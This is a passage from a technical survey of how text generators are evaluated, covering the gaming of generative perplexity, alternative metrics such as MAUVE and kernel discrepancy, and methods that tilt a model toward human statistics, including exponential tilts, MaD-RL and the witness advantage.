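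Meaningless text probably scores well because GPT-2-large is good at continuing a pattern in its context. Periodic-400 repeats itself after 400 tokens, so the scorer can predict most of the remaining 624. If it predicted them perfectly, all of the loss would come from the first 400 tokens, at about 7.6 nats each, which is a perplexity of about 2,000 for the first pass through the list. Shorter lists repeat sooner and score better. Versions with about the same word entropy as the trained models had generative perplexities between 4.7 and 7.1, far below that of human text. Similarly, if the scorer predicts the copied half of a Mirror text perfectly, the average loss halves, which reduces the perplexity to its square root.

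### Word entropy as a safeguard

Researchers already knew that repetitive text gets a low generative perplexity, so many also report word entropy, which is the entropy of the token frequencies within each text, averaged over all texts. A text that repeats a single word has a word entropy of zero.

Word entropy catches only one kind of repetition. Periodic-400 uses 400 tokens almost equally often, so its word entropy is close to $\ln 400 \approx 5.99$, which is higher than that of human text because people use a few words far more often than the rest. Word entropy also ignores the order of the tokens, so shuffling a text doesn't change it. And it is computed separately for each text, so it doesn't penalize a model that prints the same varied text every time.

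Jiang and colleagues showed this with real prose. From 512 candidate passages, they picked the one with the lowest generative perplexity among those with above-average word entropy, and copied it 512 times. The copies scored better than 512 different human passages on both generative perplexity (6.43 versus 15.14) and word entropy (5.735 versus 5.443). In another test, they changed only the names and numbers in one article to produce 512 distinct texts, which agreed at 986 of their 1,024 positions but would have passed a check for exact duplicates.

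Franca and Tong examined a possible repair. For each position, they computed the entropy of the tokens that appear there across all samples, and averaged these values to get $H_{\text{pos}}$. It is zero for Periodic, so dividing by $e^{H_{\text{pos}}}$ leaves Periodic's score unchanged and improves the scores of models with varied output. The corrected score equals

$$\exp\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R) - \mathrm{TC}}{L}\right)$$

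where $\mathrm{TC}$, the total correlation, measures how strongly the tokens at different positions depend on one another. Normal grammar creates such dependence, but so does copying. Mirror's second half depends completely on its first, and Mirror got a better corrected score than any trained diffusion model.

### Two or three texts are enough

No other score that rates each text separately would solve the problem. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) prove that a generator with at most two different outputs can reach any optimal trade-off between two such scores. Jiang and colleagues prove that at most three texts can exactly reproduce the generative perplexity and average word entropy of any collection, if all the texts have the same length.

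Both results follow from a graph with one point for every possible text, plotting its log loss under the scorer against its word entropy. A model's average log loss and average entropy give the weighted average of these points, where each text's weight is how often the model writes it. The averages of all possible models fill a region with straight edges and a text at each corner. Any point in this region lies inside some triangle of three texts, so a model that writes only those three, in the right proportions, has the same averages. The best trade-offs lie on the region's edges, where a mixture of the two texts at the ends of an edge is enough.

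For example, suppose text A has a loss of 1.5 nats per token and a word entropy of 5.2, and text B has a loss of 2.0 and a word entropy of 5.6. A program that prints each half the time has an average loss of 1.75 and an average word entropy of 5.4. If A and B are at the ends of an edge, no model with a word entropy of at least 5.4 can have a lower loss, however varied its writing is.

A better judge wouldn't change this, since the proof works for any scores. Adding more scores helps only slowly, because by Carathéodory's theorem $k+1$ texts are enough to reproduce $k$ averages. The same is true of statistic matching, where a model could match the average of a 1,000-component embedding of human text while writing only 1,001 different texts. Like the earlier counting argument, the theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training would produce it.

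### Matching the human value

Aiming for the generative perplexity of human writing, rather than the lowest possible value, removes the advantage of complete collapse but doesn't rule out nonsense. Pillutla and colleagues built a program that generates nonsense with nearly the same perplexity as human writing. It draws the first 15% of a text's tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, then chooses each later token to bring the perplexity of the text so far as close as possible to the human value. The resulting text differed from the human perplexity by only 0.05 but had a MAUVE of 0.06. Text from ordinary top-p sampling differed by 1.54 and had a MAUVE of 0.94.

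The measure also misranked standard ways of generating text. Always choosing the most likely token scored better than unmodified sampling, with a gap from the human perplexity of 11.3 rather than 19.3. But the output of that method was highly repetitive and had a MAUVE score of 0.02, compared with 0.88 for sampling.

### Rounding errors in random numbers

A rounding error had a similar effect in real research for a time. To draw a token, a program can add random noise to the log probability of every candidate and pick the one with the highest total. The noise is $-\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With the usual 32-bit numbers, $u$ gets no closer to 1 than $1 - 2^{-24}$, so the noise never exceeds about 16.6. Very rare tokens need more noise than that to get the highest total, so the program picks them less often than it should.

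In a single draw, this error affects only tokens with a probability below about one in 17 million. But masked diffusion models make many draws for each position, and in each draw the position can also stay blank. At the start of a 1,024-step run, each token has only about a thousandth of its full probability in any one draw, so the error affects tokens with a full probability below about one in 16,000, including many ordinary names and technical terms.

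*Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) identified an error caused by sampling with 32-bit random numbers. The error acts like a lower temperature and makes the text less varied. Earlier papers had reported that masked diffusion models beat autoregressive ones on generative perplexity, and Zheng and colleagues attribute this lead to the error. Amin and colleagues later measured the error's effect on the public MDLM model. Switching from 64-bit to 32-bit random numbers lowered generative perplexity only from 357.6 to 338.7 with 16 steps, but from 107.1 to 42.5 with 1,024 steps.

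Later codebases made 64-bit numbers the default, but some recent results may still use 32-bit numbers. For MDLM with 1,024 steps, Franca and Tong report a generative perplexity of 110.5, while Jiang and colleagues, a few weeks later, report 42.25. The difference is probably due to precision, since the two values are very close to the 64-bit and 32-bit results above. Jiang and colleagues also counted 29,405 different word forms in 1,024 MDLM texts, compared with 44,019 in human texts and 49,477 in texts from an autoregressive model. A sampler that rarely picks rare tokens would produce such a gap.

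### When a lower score does mean better text

A lower generative perplexity can still be a real improvement. Amin and colleagues deliberately sharpened the same MDLM model's sampling by using a temperature of 0.9 and 32-bit numbers. With 1,024 steps, its generative perplexity fell from 107.1 to 21.8.

To test whether the text was better, the researchers gave a judge model groups of eight outputs from the same generator. The judge rated each output for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from degenerate text, and grouped the eight by topic. The researchers used these results to calculate quality and diversity scores from 0 to 10. Sharper sampling raised quality from 5.15 to 5.47 and diversity from 8.07 to 8.75. It also raised both scores at 16, 64 and 256 steps. Four other judge models also rated quality higher at every number of steps, although 7 of the 20 comparisons were not statistically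 significant. Word entropy, the usual safeguard, fell from 5.63 to 5.01 at 1,024 steps, so it would have counted against the better sampler.

Sharper sampling helps because a diffusion model fills in several tokens at once. It draws the tokens within a step independently, so it can write "New Angeles" as the name of a city. Suppose people write "hot tea" or "iced coffee" 70% of the time and "hot coffee" or "iced tea" 30% of the time, and a perfect model fills in both words over two steps. Half the time, both words fall in the same step, and the model produces one of the common pairs in only 50% of those cases. Otherwise, it chooses the second word based on the first and produces a common pair 70% of the time. The overall rate is therefore 60%, below the 70% in human text. A lower temperature that raises the model's 70% to 90% brings the overall rate up to 70%.

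Sharpening makes the model worse at predicting human text. In tests with three versions of MDLM and five numbers of steps, it always increased the loss on masked tokens, by 0.036 to 0.068 nats per token. This is another case in which a worse fit to human text gives better samples. Here the sampling procedure is at fault, since even a perfect model would need sharpening.

A lower generative perplexity did not mean higher quality when Amin and colleagues compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a model that was distilled, or trained to imitate a slower model while generating text in fewer steps. DiDi-Instruct's generative perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than MDLM's in all eight comparisons, whether the scorer was GPT-2-large or a newer model with 8 billion parameters. But the judge rated MDLM higher on quality in seven comparisons, with a tie in the eighth, and higher on diversity in all eight.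 DiDi-Instruct often repeated whole chunks of sensible sentences, which are easy to predict the second time. The comparison used only 40 outputs per model and setting, and the researchers have not yet checked the judge's scores thoroughly against human ratings.

Franca and Tong's results help explain why the measure lasted so long. They had several language models choose between pairs of texts. Nemotron was the most decisive of these judges, and its ranking of the twelve trained models agreed closely with the ranking by generative perplexity, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Adding the four untrained programs reduced the correlation to 0.46. This fits the pattern of extremal Goodhart failure, in which a score tracks quality among ordinary outputs but not among unusual ones.

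Generative perplexity can also be misleading for trained models. CoBit-M had the lowest of the twelve models, at 19.3, but ranked last on average across six measures of agreement with human text. Its outputs shared far more phrases with one another than human texts do. With more sampling steps, its generative perplexity fell below the human value while its texts moved further from human writing on another measure. Nemotron still ranked it third, because it judged two texts at a time, which doesn't reveal that a model writes much the same thing every time.

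### Perplexity–entropy frontiers

*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) proposes comparing models' generative perplexity and entropy over a range of temperatures, because a comparison at a single setting can mislead. Choosing temperatures between 0.875 and 1 was enough to put three diffusion models in completely different orders, without any obvious sign of degenerate text. The decomposition explains why, since generative perplexity drops by about 10% if entropy falls by 0.1 nats per token and the KL divergence stays the same.

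They therefore plot each model's generative perplexity against its word entropy at many temperatures and compare the resulting curves, or frontiers, at the same entropy. Half of the human texts in their sample had a word entropy between 5.37 and 5.55, so this is a natural range for the comparison. A model whose curve is better throughout is better at any temperature, not just the one its developers chose.

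The method assumes that a model with higher word entropy also has higher entropy over whole texts. Pynadath and colleagues argue this is reasonable because word entropy approximates the average entropy at each position, which limits the entropy of the whole text. That may hold for ordinary models at different temperatures, but it fails for Periodic-400, which has the highest word entropy in Franca and Tong's comparison and no variety between texts. On a frontier plot, Periodic-400 would beat Plaid on both axes. A developer who optimised for the best frontier could therefore end up with a model that produces only two texts at each point.

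### Comparing collections of texts

Other replacements compare a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. To compute MAUVE, a program turns every text into an embedding with GPT-2-large and groups all the embeddings into clusters, 500 by default in the original work. It then calculates the share of human texts in each cluster, $\tilde P$, and the share of generated texts, $\tilde G$. Their KL divergence would be infinite if a cluster contained texts from only one source, so the program compares each with a mixture, $M_\lambda = \lambda\tilde P + (1-\lambda)\tilde G$. Every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a point with the coordinates

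$$\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde G\,\|\,M_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P\,\|\,M_\lambda)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. The first coordinate falls when the model writes things people don't, and the second falls when it fails to write things people do.

Pillutla and colleagues asked people to compare texts from eight combinations of GPT-2 model and sampling method. MAUVE's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with how human-like people found the texts, compared with 0.81 for generative perplexity. However, MAUVE can miss local errors. When Jiang and colleagues replaced 13 tokens in every 128-token passage with tokens from another passage, generative perplexity rose from 26.0 to 44.2, but MAUVE only fell from 0.960 to 0.958. Rearranging the passages in blocks had an equally small effect on MAUVE. Putting two spaces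 between words, which a reader would hardly mind, cut it to 0.07.

MAUVE also depends on the number of texts. Every model in Franca and Tong's comparison had a higher MAUVE with 128 texts than with 1,024, and one model dropped from fourth place to eighth as the number rose. Replacing the network that computes the embeddings can change the ranking much more than replacing the formula that compares them. If the clusters stayed fixed during training, a model could reach a perfect MAUVE by storing one text for each cluster and outputting those texts in the right proportions. Recomputing the clusters makes this harder, probably because many copies of a text form their own cluster.

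Jiang and colleagues propose Kernel Text Discrepancy, a squared maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel. GPT-2-large produces a vector at each token, and the measure represents a text by the last vector and by the spread of these vectors along 128 random directions, so it reflects both how the text ends and how its parts differ from one another. The table shows its results on five damaged collections of 1,024 texts, all with a lower generative perplexity than human text.

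| Collection | Generative perplexity | Word entropy | MAUVE | Kernel Text Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 14.91 | 5.44 | 0.962 | 0.000 |
| One passage, copied | 6.43 | 5.74 | 0.004 | 1.020 |
| One article, names and numbers changed | 5.54 | 5.24 | 0.004 | 0.939 |
| A passage repeated within each text | 4.62 | 5.26 | 0.052 | 0.246 |
| Unrelated passages joined together | 11.42 | 5.58 | 0.826 | 0.043 |
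| Mixture of repeated and joined texts | 11.37 | 5.44 | 0.639 | 0.029 |

Kernel Text Discrepancy detects rare faults poorly. If a share $\varepsilon$ of a model's texts is bad and the rest are perfect, the discrepancy is $\varepsilon^2$ times that of the bad texts alone, which is at most 2. A model that wrote gibberish 10% of the time would therefore score 0.02 at worst. An ordinary autoregressive model scored 0.017 in the same benchmark, and the best diffusion model 0.026. A model that left out a topic found in 1% of human texts would have a discrepancy of at most 0.0002, although its log loss on human text would be infinite. Optimising this measure would do little to remove a model's last errors or make it cover uncommon subjects. Jiang and colleagues recommend counting duplicates, invalid outputs and important subgroups separately.

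Franca and Tong's own proposal, Jeffreys coding divergence, uses no neural network. They fit one text compressor to human texts and another to generated texts, then measure how many extra bits per byte each needs to compress new text from the other source. A large excess on human text indicates that the generated text lacks variety, and a large excess on generated text indicates that it is unrealistic. For ELF-M, which human raters and judge models rated well, the excess was 0.181 bits per byte on human text and 0.050 on generated text, which suggests that it writes realistic text but leaves out much of what people write. For Periodic-400, the excess on human text was 5.94.

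The compressor predicts each bit from at most 20 earlier bits, or two and a half characters of plain English, so nonsense can easily score well on the measure. A program that generated text from the human compressor's predictions would have a divergence close to zero, but would write strings of letters that only look like English. Franca and Tong suggest checking that any new measure ranks their four programs last. Jeffreys coding divergence passes this test, although Mirror's value on OpenWebText, 0.479, is only slightly worse than CoBit-M's 0.456. Nonsense could still score well on it, so passing the test doesn't show that a measure is safe to optimise.

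### Judging outputs in groups

GroupEval, the group-level judging that Amin and colleagues used, is meant to detect both bad texts and repetitive collections. To score diversity, it takes the entropy of the kinds of content in a group of $n$ outputs, divides it by its maximum, $\ln n$, and multiplies the result by ten and by the share of valid outputs. Eight valid outputs score 10 if they are all about different things and 0 if they are all versions of the same thing. A generator with only two texts can't exceed $10 \times \ln 2/\ln 8 \approx 3.3$, whereas the MDLM samplers scored between 6 and 9. Changing names within a template doesn't count as new content, so the judge should also catch the doctored articles that escape a search for duplicates.

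The results depend heavily on the judge. One of Franca and Tong's four judge models did not pick a winner in 93% of comparisons, and it ranked random common words third among all the sources. Optimising a model against any one judge would also reward whatever that judge overrates, as with the reward models in the previous section. And because GroupEval does not compare the outputs with human text, a model could score well on diversity while avoiding most of the subjects people write about.

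Small groups also make it hard to detect a program that just prints stored texts. If the program stored only 100 good texts on different subjects, 75% of groups of eight would contain no repeats.

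## Can chosen statistics be corrected without losing what likelihood taught?

A developer whose model has one known fault, such as a habit of using too many dashes, doesn't have to replace likelihood with another objective. The developer can keep the likelihood-trained model $Q$ and look for the smallest change that gives the chosen statistics their human averages. If $\phi$ is the vector of statistics and $P$ is the distribution of human text, the corrected distribution $Q^*$ solves

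$$\min_{C}\ \mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,Q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_C[\phi] = \mathbb{E}_P[\phi]$$

Of the many distributions with the right averages, this rule picks the one closest to the original model.

### The exponential tilt and its guarantee

The solution is an exponential tilt of the original model:

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x)}}{Z}$$

The weights $\theta$ take whatever values bring the averages into line, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the closest distribution, let $C$ be any distribution with the required averages. Then

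$$\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,Q) - \mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,Q^*) = \mathbb{E}_C\left[\ln\frac{Q^*(x)}{Q(x)}\right] = \theta\cdot\mathbb{E}_C[\phi] - \ln Z$$

The right-hand side depends on $C$ only through its averages, so it is the same for every $C$ that qualifies. $Q^*$ itself qualifies, and its divergence from itself is zero, so the right-hand side must equal $\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\,\|\,Q)$. This gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,Q) = \mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,Q^*) + \mathrm{KL}(Q^*\,\|\,Q)$$

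The divergences add up like the squared sides of a right-angled triangle, so no qualifying distribution can be closer to $Q$ than $Q^*$ is. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) call this additive relation the Pythagorean identity in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*.

Human text has the human averages by definition, so $P$ can take the place of $C$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q^*) = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q^*\,\|\,Q)$$

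Log loss on human text therefore falls by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(Q^*\,\|\,Q)$. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) prove the result in this form in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*. It is consistent with the earlier finding that matching statistics and maximizing likelihood select the same member of an exponential family. Braverman and colleagues' entropy correction is the special case in which the statistic is $\ln Q(x)$.

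The guarantee holds for any statistic, even a pointless one or the output of an unreliable classifier, as long as the developer measures human and model text the same way. The target averages must also lie strictly inside the range that reweighting the model's texts can produce. This is a rough version of the condition, which *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) gives precisely. A target at the edge of the range needs an infinite weight. For example, if people never do something that the model sometimes does, the correction discards every text in which it happens.

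### Correcting the number of dashes

Suppose that 20% of human texts contain a dash, compared with 50% of a model's texts. Let $\phi$ be 1 for a text with a dash and 0 for any other. The tilt multiplies the probability of every text with a dash by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and of every other text by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, which corresponds to $\theta = \ln 0.25 \approx -1.386$ and $Z = 0.625$. Log loss on human text falls by

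$$0.2\ln 0.4 + 0.8\ln 1.6 \approx 0.193 \text{ nats per text}$$

A cruder fix is to have a program delete the dashes from three fifths of the texts that contain them. This also brings the rate down to 20%, but it creates new texts instead of reweighting existing ones. "The plan – cheap and quick – failed" becomes "The plan cheap and quick failed". If people never write the edited texts, the deletions don't make any human text more likely, and human texts with dashes keep only 0.4 times their former probability. Log loss then rises by $-0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.183$ nats. If the edited texts read like ordinary human ones, log loss may fall.

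The guarantee for the tilt covers likelihood, not quality. Suppose a tenth of the model's texts without dashes are gibberish, and none of those with dashes are. The tilt then raises gibberish from 5% to 8% of all texts, even though log loss on human text falls by 0.193 nats.

The gain in likelihood is also small, at about 0.001 nats per token (0.193 nats over 200 tokens). *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* made the same objection to an early version of the idea, which Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2001. Their models scored whole sentences on features such as coherence. Even a feature worth a full bit per sentence would gain only 0.05 bits per word in a 20-word sentence.

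Tilts also arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises a reward $r(x)$ minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The ideal solution is proportional to $Q(x)e^{r(x)/\beta}$. Smith and colleagues use this connection to turn the matching problem into ordinary reward training. If a text with a dash gets a reward of $-1$, setting $\beta$ to 0.72 gives the human rate of 20%, while setting it to 0.1 leaves dashes in fewer than one text in 20,000. A developer who maximises a reward has to choose the strength of the tilt, whereas matching derives it from human data.

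### Why exact tilts are hard to sample

The dash tilt is easy to sample from. A program can generate texts from the original model, keep every text without a dash, and keep each of the others with probability 0.25. It keeps 62.5% of the texts, and a fifth of those have a dash. But each added correction shrinks the fraction kept. If ten unrelated habits each needed a correction of this size, the program would keep 0.9% of its texts, and with twenty it would keep one in 12,000.

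Correcting each token during generation would avoid this waste, but, as with whole-text temperature, the right correction depends on what follows. As Ji and colleagues show, the tilted probability of the next token is

$$Q^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x)} \mid x_{\le t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x)} \mid x_{<t}\right]}$$

Suppose that 90% of the model's texts that open with "Honestly" later use a dash. The tilt multiplies the probability of this opening by $0.9\times0.4 + 0.1\times1.6 = 0.52$, before any dash has appeared. If only 10% of the texts with another opening use a dash, that opening's multiplier is 1.48. Lowering the probability of the dash token alone would leave both openings as common as before and make sentences that would have used a dash continue some other way. Calculating the multipliers exactly requires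 the same infeasible sum as whole-text temperature.

Khalifa and colleagues point out that a program can compute how much more probable one text is than another under the tilted distribution, but can't directly draw a text from it. Markov chain methods, which repeatedly propose random changes to a text and accept some of them, eventually reach the right distribution, but they can be extremely slow, and it is hard to tell when they have run for long enough.

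### Training a model to imitate the tilt

Khalifa and colleagues' solution is to train a second autoregressive model to imitate the tilt. They first generate many texts from the original model and adjust $\theta$ until the averages of these texts, weighted by $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x)}$, reach the targets. The new model starts as a copy of the original. At each step, a generator produces a text, and training raises the new model's log probability of that text in proportion to

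$$\frac{Q(x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x)}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ under the generator}}$$

This amounts to maximum likelihood training on texts from the tilt, because the ratio corrects for sampling from a different distribution. The original model generates the texts at first, and the new model replaces it whenever the new model is closer to the tilt than the current generator.

The method was tested on a version of GPT-2 that writes Wikipedia-style biographies. The goal in one run was to make half of the biographies about women, and another run had targets for four professions at once.

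| Share of biographies | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

The model came close to the targets that required small changes and fell well short of the others. The researchers chose these targets rather than computing them from human text, so the identity doesn't imply that meeting them lowers log loss. If 7.4% of real Wikipedia biographies were about women, an exact tilt to 50% would raise log loss on those biographies by about 0.43 nats per text. That increase is acceptable to somebody who wants a different balance from Wikipedia's.

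The researchers also compared their method with reward maximisation in 17 experiments where every text had to have some property, such as containing a certain word or sounding very positive. Plain reward maximisation soon gave nearly all texts the property but produced strings such as "high quality performance high quality performance". Maximising the tilt's own probability left even less variety. When the researchers sampled 10,000 very positive texts from a model trained this way, every one was the same line thanking someone for supporting local journalism. With a KL penalty added to the reward, two texts still made up 80% of the sample. Their distributional method kept the most variety overall, but not all of its texts had the required property.

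### Choosing among candidate texts

Ji and colleagues don't change the model's parameters. They object that a second autoregressive model can't represent everything that a tilt can. They generate 25 continuations of a prompt at a temperature slightly below 1, compute a weight $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x)}$ for each, and pick one at random with probability proportional to its weight.

They matched nine statistics at once: six measures of repetition, the similarity of a continuation to its prompt, a measure of diversity, and generative perplexity under GPT-2 XL. The human averages came from 512 texts. The table gives some results for GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia articles.

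| Source of text | Repeated four-word sequences | Similarity to prompt | Generative perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.48% | 62.3 | 23.2 | – |
| Top-k | 2.11% | 60.9 | 10.1 | 0.778 |
| Top-p | 1.19% | 57.3 | 17.3 | 0.783 |
| Matched statistics | 0.42% | 62.5 | 22.8 | 0.881 |

MAUVE was not among the targets, so its rise suggests that the texts became more like human ones in ways that the nine statistics don't capture directly. But each statistic needs its own constraint. Without the constraint on similarity to the prompt, that similarity fell to 57.6, and without the constraints on repeated sequences, the share of repeated four-word sequences rose to 3.57%.

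Annotators judged the new method's continuations more coherent in 66% of comparisons and top-p's in 15%, with the rest tied. The new method also won on fluency and informativeness, by smaller margins. It generates 25 texts to output one, but in parallel, so each output took only 1.35 times as long as always choosing the most likely token.

The effect on likelihood is less clear. Ji and colleagues report that perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 23.1 to 22.0 for GPT-2 XL, and from 16.4 to 16.2 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters. However, their calculation replaces $Z$, a sum over all possible texts, with a sum over the test texts, so it doesn't give the perplexity of the exact tilt. The larger drop also looks too big for this sampler. It is about 0.05 nats per token, or 9 nats over a text of 180 tokens, and by the identity the tilt would have to diverge from the original model by that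 much. Choosing one of 25 candidates can't make any text more than 25 times as likely, so the sampler can diverge from the model that generates them by at most $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$ nats.

### Rewarding categories that are too rare

Two papers from September 2026 correct how often a model's answers fall into each category, such as each language, using the kind of reinforcement learning that developers already use for reasoning. Both build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of rollouts for each prompt, each rollout gets a reward, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

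*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues at Meta, 2026) counts how often each category occurs in the group. In the simplest version, a rollout's reward is the target share of its category minus the observed share. Suppose the target is 20% for each of five languages, and a group of 16 solutions has eight in English and two in French. Each English solution gets $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, and each French one gets $0.2 - 0.125 = 0.075$. Other versions derive the reward from the KL divergence, in either direction, or from the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The reward from $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target})$, for instance, is the logarithm of the ratio of the target share to the observed share.

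They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematical problems in five human languages and programming problems in five programming languages. By default, it wrote almost every solution in English or Python, so they first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages of each kind. They then rewarded a combination of correctness and how closely the proportions of languages matched a target. One target was an equal split, and the other excluded the first two languages and divided the outputs equally among the rest. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the results and the second target. It also gives the accuracy of the matched models, across both targets and all four rewards, and of a model trained only for correctness.

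| Problems | Divergence, simple reward | Divergence, log-ratio reward | Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.0218 | 0.0064 | 80.2–84.0% | 86.7% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 0.0291 | 0.0065 | 38.1–45.4% | 46.7% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 0.0949 | 0.0059 | 31.7–35.2% | 37.9% |

The simple reward probably did worst because it stays small when a category becomes rare. If the target is one third and only one rollout in 16 belongs to the category, the simple reward is 0.27, while the log ratio is 1.67. When trained only for correctness, the model lost the balance and drifted mostly into Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests.

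Models trained to match proportions were 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than models trained only for correctness. Their accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below to 10.4 points above that of the fine-tuned model they started from. Part of the loss may come from the mixture of languages, since the model solves fewer problems correctly in some languages than in others. But each model chose which problems to answer in which language, so the experiment can't separate this effect from a change in skill. Kulkarni and colleagues measured accuracy only on these kinds of problem, so their results are weak evidence about general ability.

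### The witness advantage

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, start by observing that a chatbot can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to sample from it. When they asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%.

Scoring a whole group on how well it matches the target doesn't help, because every rollout then has the same score and GRPO subtracts the average. Arabi and colleagues also split 256 rollouts into four groups and compared their scores, but on most of the training distributions the typical error ended where it had started. They instead give each rollout a separate reward, the witness advantage. If $T(x)$ is the target probability of outcome $x$, rollout $i$ gets

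$$A_i = 2\left(T(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

where $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other rollouts with the same outcome. This is almost twice MaD-RL's simple reward, except that the rollout doesn't count towards its own frequency. Counting it would push the model to concentrate on fewer outcomes. Averaged over the model's outputs, the training step is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[A\,\nabla\ln Q(x)\right] = \sum_x 2\left(T(x)-Q(x)\right)\nabla Q(x) = -\nabla\sum_x\left(Q(x)-T(x)\right)^2$$

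The last sum is the squared maximum mean discrepancy with a kernel that equals 1 for identical outcomes and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the group average reintroduces a weak bias towards fewer outcomes. For groups of 64, this bias can shift the best solution by at most 0.016 in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability).

They trained the model on 80 distributions of five types, such as biased coins and Poisson distributions. They measured error as total variation minus the amount a perfect sampler would show by chance. Excluding one type with many rare outcomes, this error fell from 0.477 to 0.101 on the training distributions and from 0.483 to 0.161 on the same types with new parameters. On five types the model had never seen, it fell from 0.589 to 0.376.

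The model's general ability hardly changed. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went from 58.4% to 58.3%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 51.2% to 52.8%. Minimising log loss against the same target distributions gave a better fit to the training distributions and the new parameters, and reached 0.406 on the new types. But it cut the MMLU score to 48.2% and the IFEval score to 28.1%. So training with log loss on a narrow set of targets can damage much of what the model had learned from log loss on human text.

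A second experiment used real human averages. Its targets included opinion survey answers from people in different countries, which the prompt stated as percentages, and draws from urns of coloured balls. Training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of both kinds, and 61% to 72% on a separate task about readers' book preferences. This time the MMLU score fell by 2.1 points, more than the researchers could attribute to noise.

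Each of these tasks has a short list of possible outcomes that a program can recognise. Arabi and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work. Jelassi and colleagues' energy-based fine-tuning applies matching to such text by comparing average embeddings.

### Wrong targets and small samples

Log loss is guaranteed to fall only if the target is the true human average. In the dash example, a developer might get the target wrong by taking it from newspapers for a model that writes emails. The table shows how log loss changes if the true rate is 20% and the developer aims for a different rate.

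| Target dash rate | Change in log loss on human text (nats per text) |
|---|---|
| 35% | −0.139 |
| 20% | −0.193 |
| 5% | −0.053 |
| 2% | +0.105 |
| 0% | infinite |

Any target between about 3.6% and 50% improves on the original model, so a single correction can tolerate fairly large errors in the target. Setting the target too low is more dangerous than stopping early, because the model then assigns very low probability to texts that people do write.

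Small samples can produce the worst case by chance. If the developer samples only ten human texts, there is an 11% chance that none has a dash, and a tilt to match that average would ban dashes. If a feature appears in 1% of human texts, even a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it.

Errors also add up over many statistics. Under a standard approximation, the expected loss from estimating $k$ averages from $n$ human texts is about $k/2n$ nats per text, provided that the statistics vary about as much in human text as under the tilt. With Ji and colleagues' nine statistics and 512 texts, this is only 0.009 nats. With 200 statistics, it would be 0.195 nats, enough to cancel a gain as large as the one from correcting the dashes.

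The model's own samples can fail in a similar way. To fit $\theta$, a program reweights a finite set of generated texts, and if none of them has a dash, no weights can bring the average to 20%. With many statistics, there is almost certain to be some combination that the samples can't match. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, the fitted weights no longer existed with more than about 30 constraints. The same problem appears in MaD-RL, where a language with a positive target fell below 2% of outputs in some runs. Once every rollout in a group is in the same language, they all get the same reward for proportions, so that reward no longer pushes the model toward the missing language.

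Smith and colleagues' other method avoids fitting $\theta$ altogether. It minimises

$$\left\|\mathbb{E}_C[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_P[\phi]\right\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(C\,\|\,Q)$$

by gradient steps on the model's current outputs, and it coped with up to 1,000 constraints in the same simulations. The ideal solution is still a tilt, but one that stops short of the target. For the dashes, a $\lambda$ of 0.04 would leave the rate at about 22.5%, and a $\lambda$ of 1 would leave it at 40%.

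## Does a trained discriminator solve the problem of choosing statistics?

A developer can leave the choice of statistics to a second network, the discriminator. In adversarial training, the discriminator learns to tell the model's texts from human ones, while the model learns to produce texts that the discriminator classifies as human. Any difference the discriminator finds becomes the next statistic to match, so the model can't succeed by matching a fixed list of statistics and getting everything else wrong. For ordinary language models, however, likelihood training has turned out to be a more efficient way to get much the same result.

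### How a discriminator picks a statistic

Let $f(x)$, between 0 and 1, be the discriminator's suspicion that a text came from the model. Its advantage is the difference between its averages on model text and on human text:

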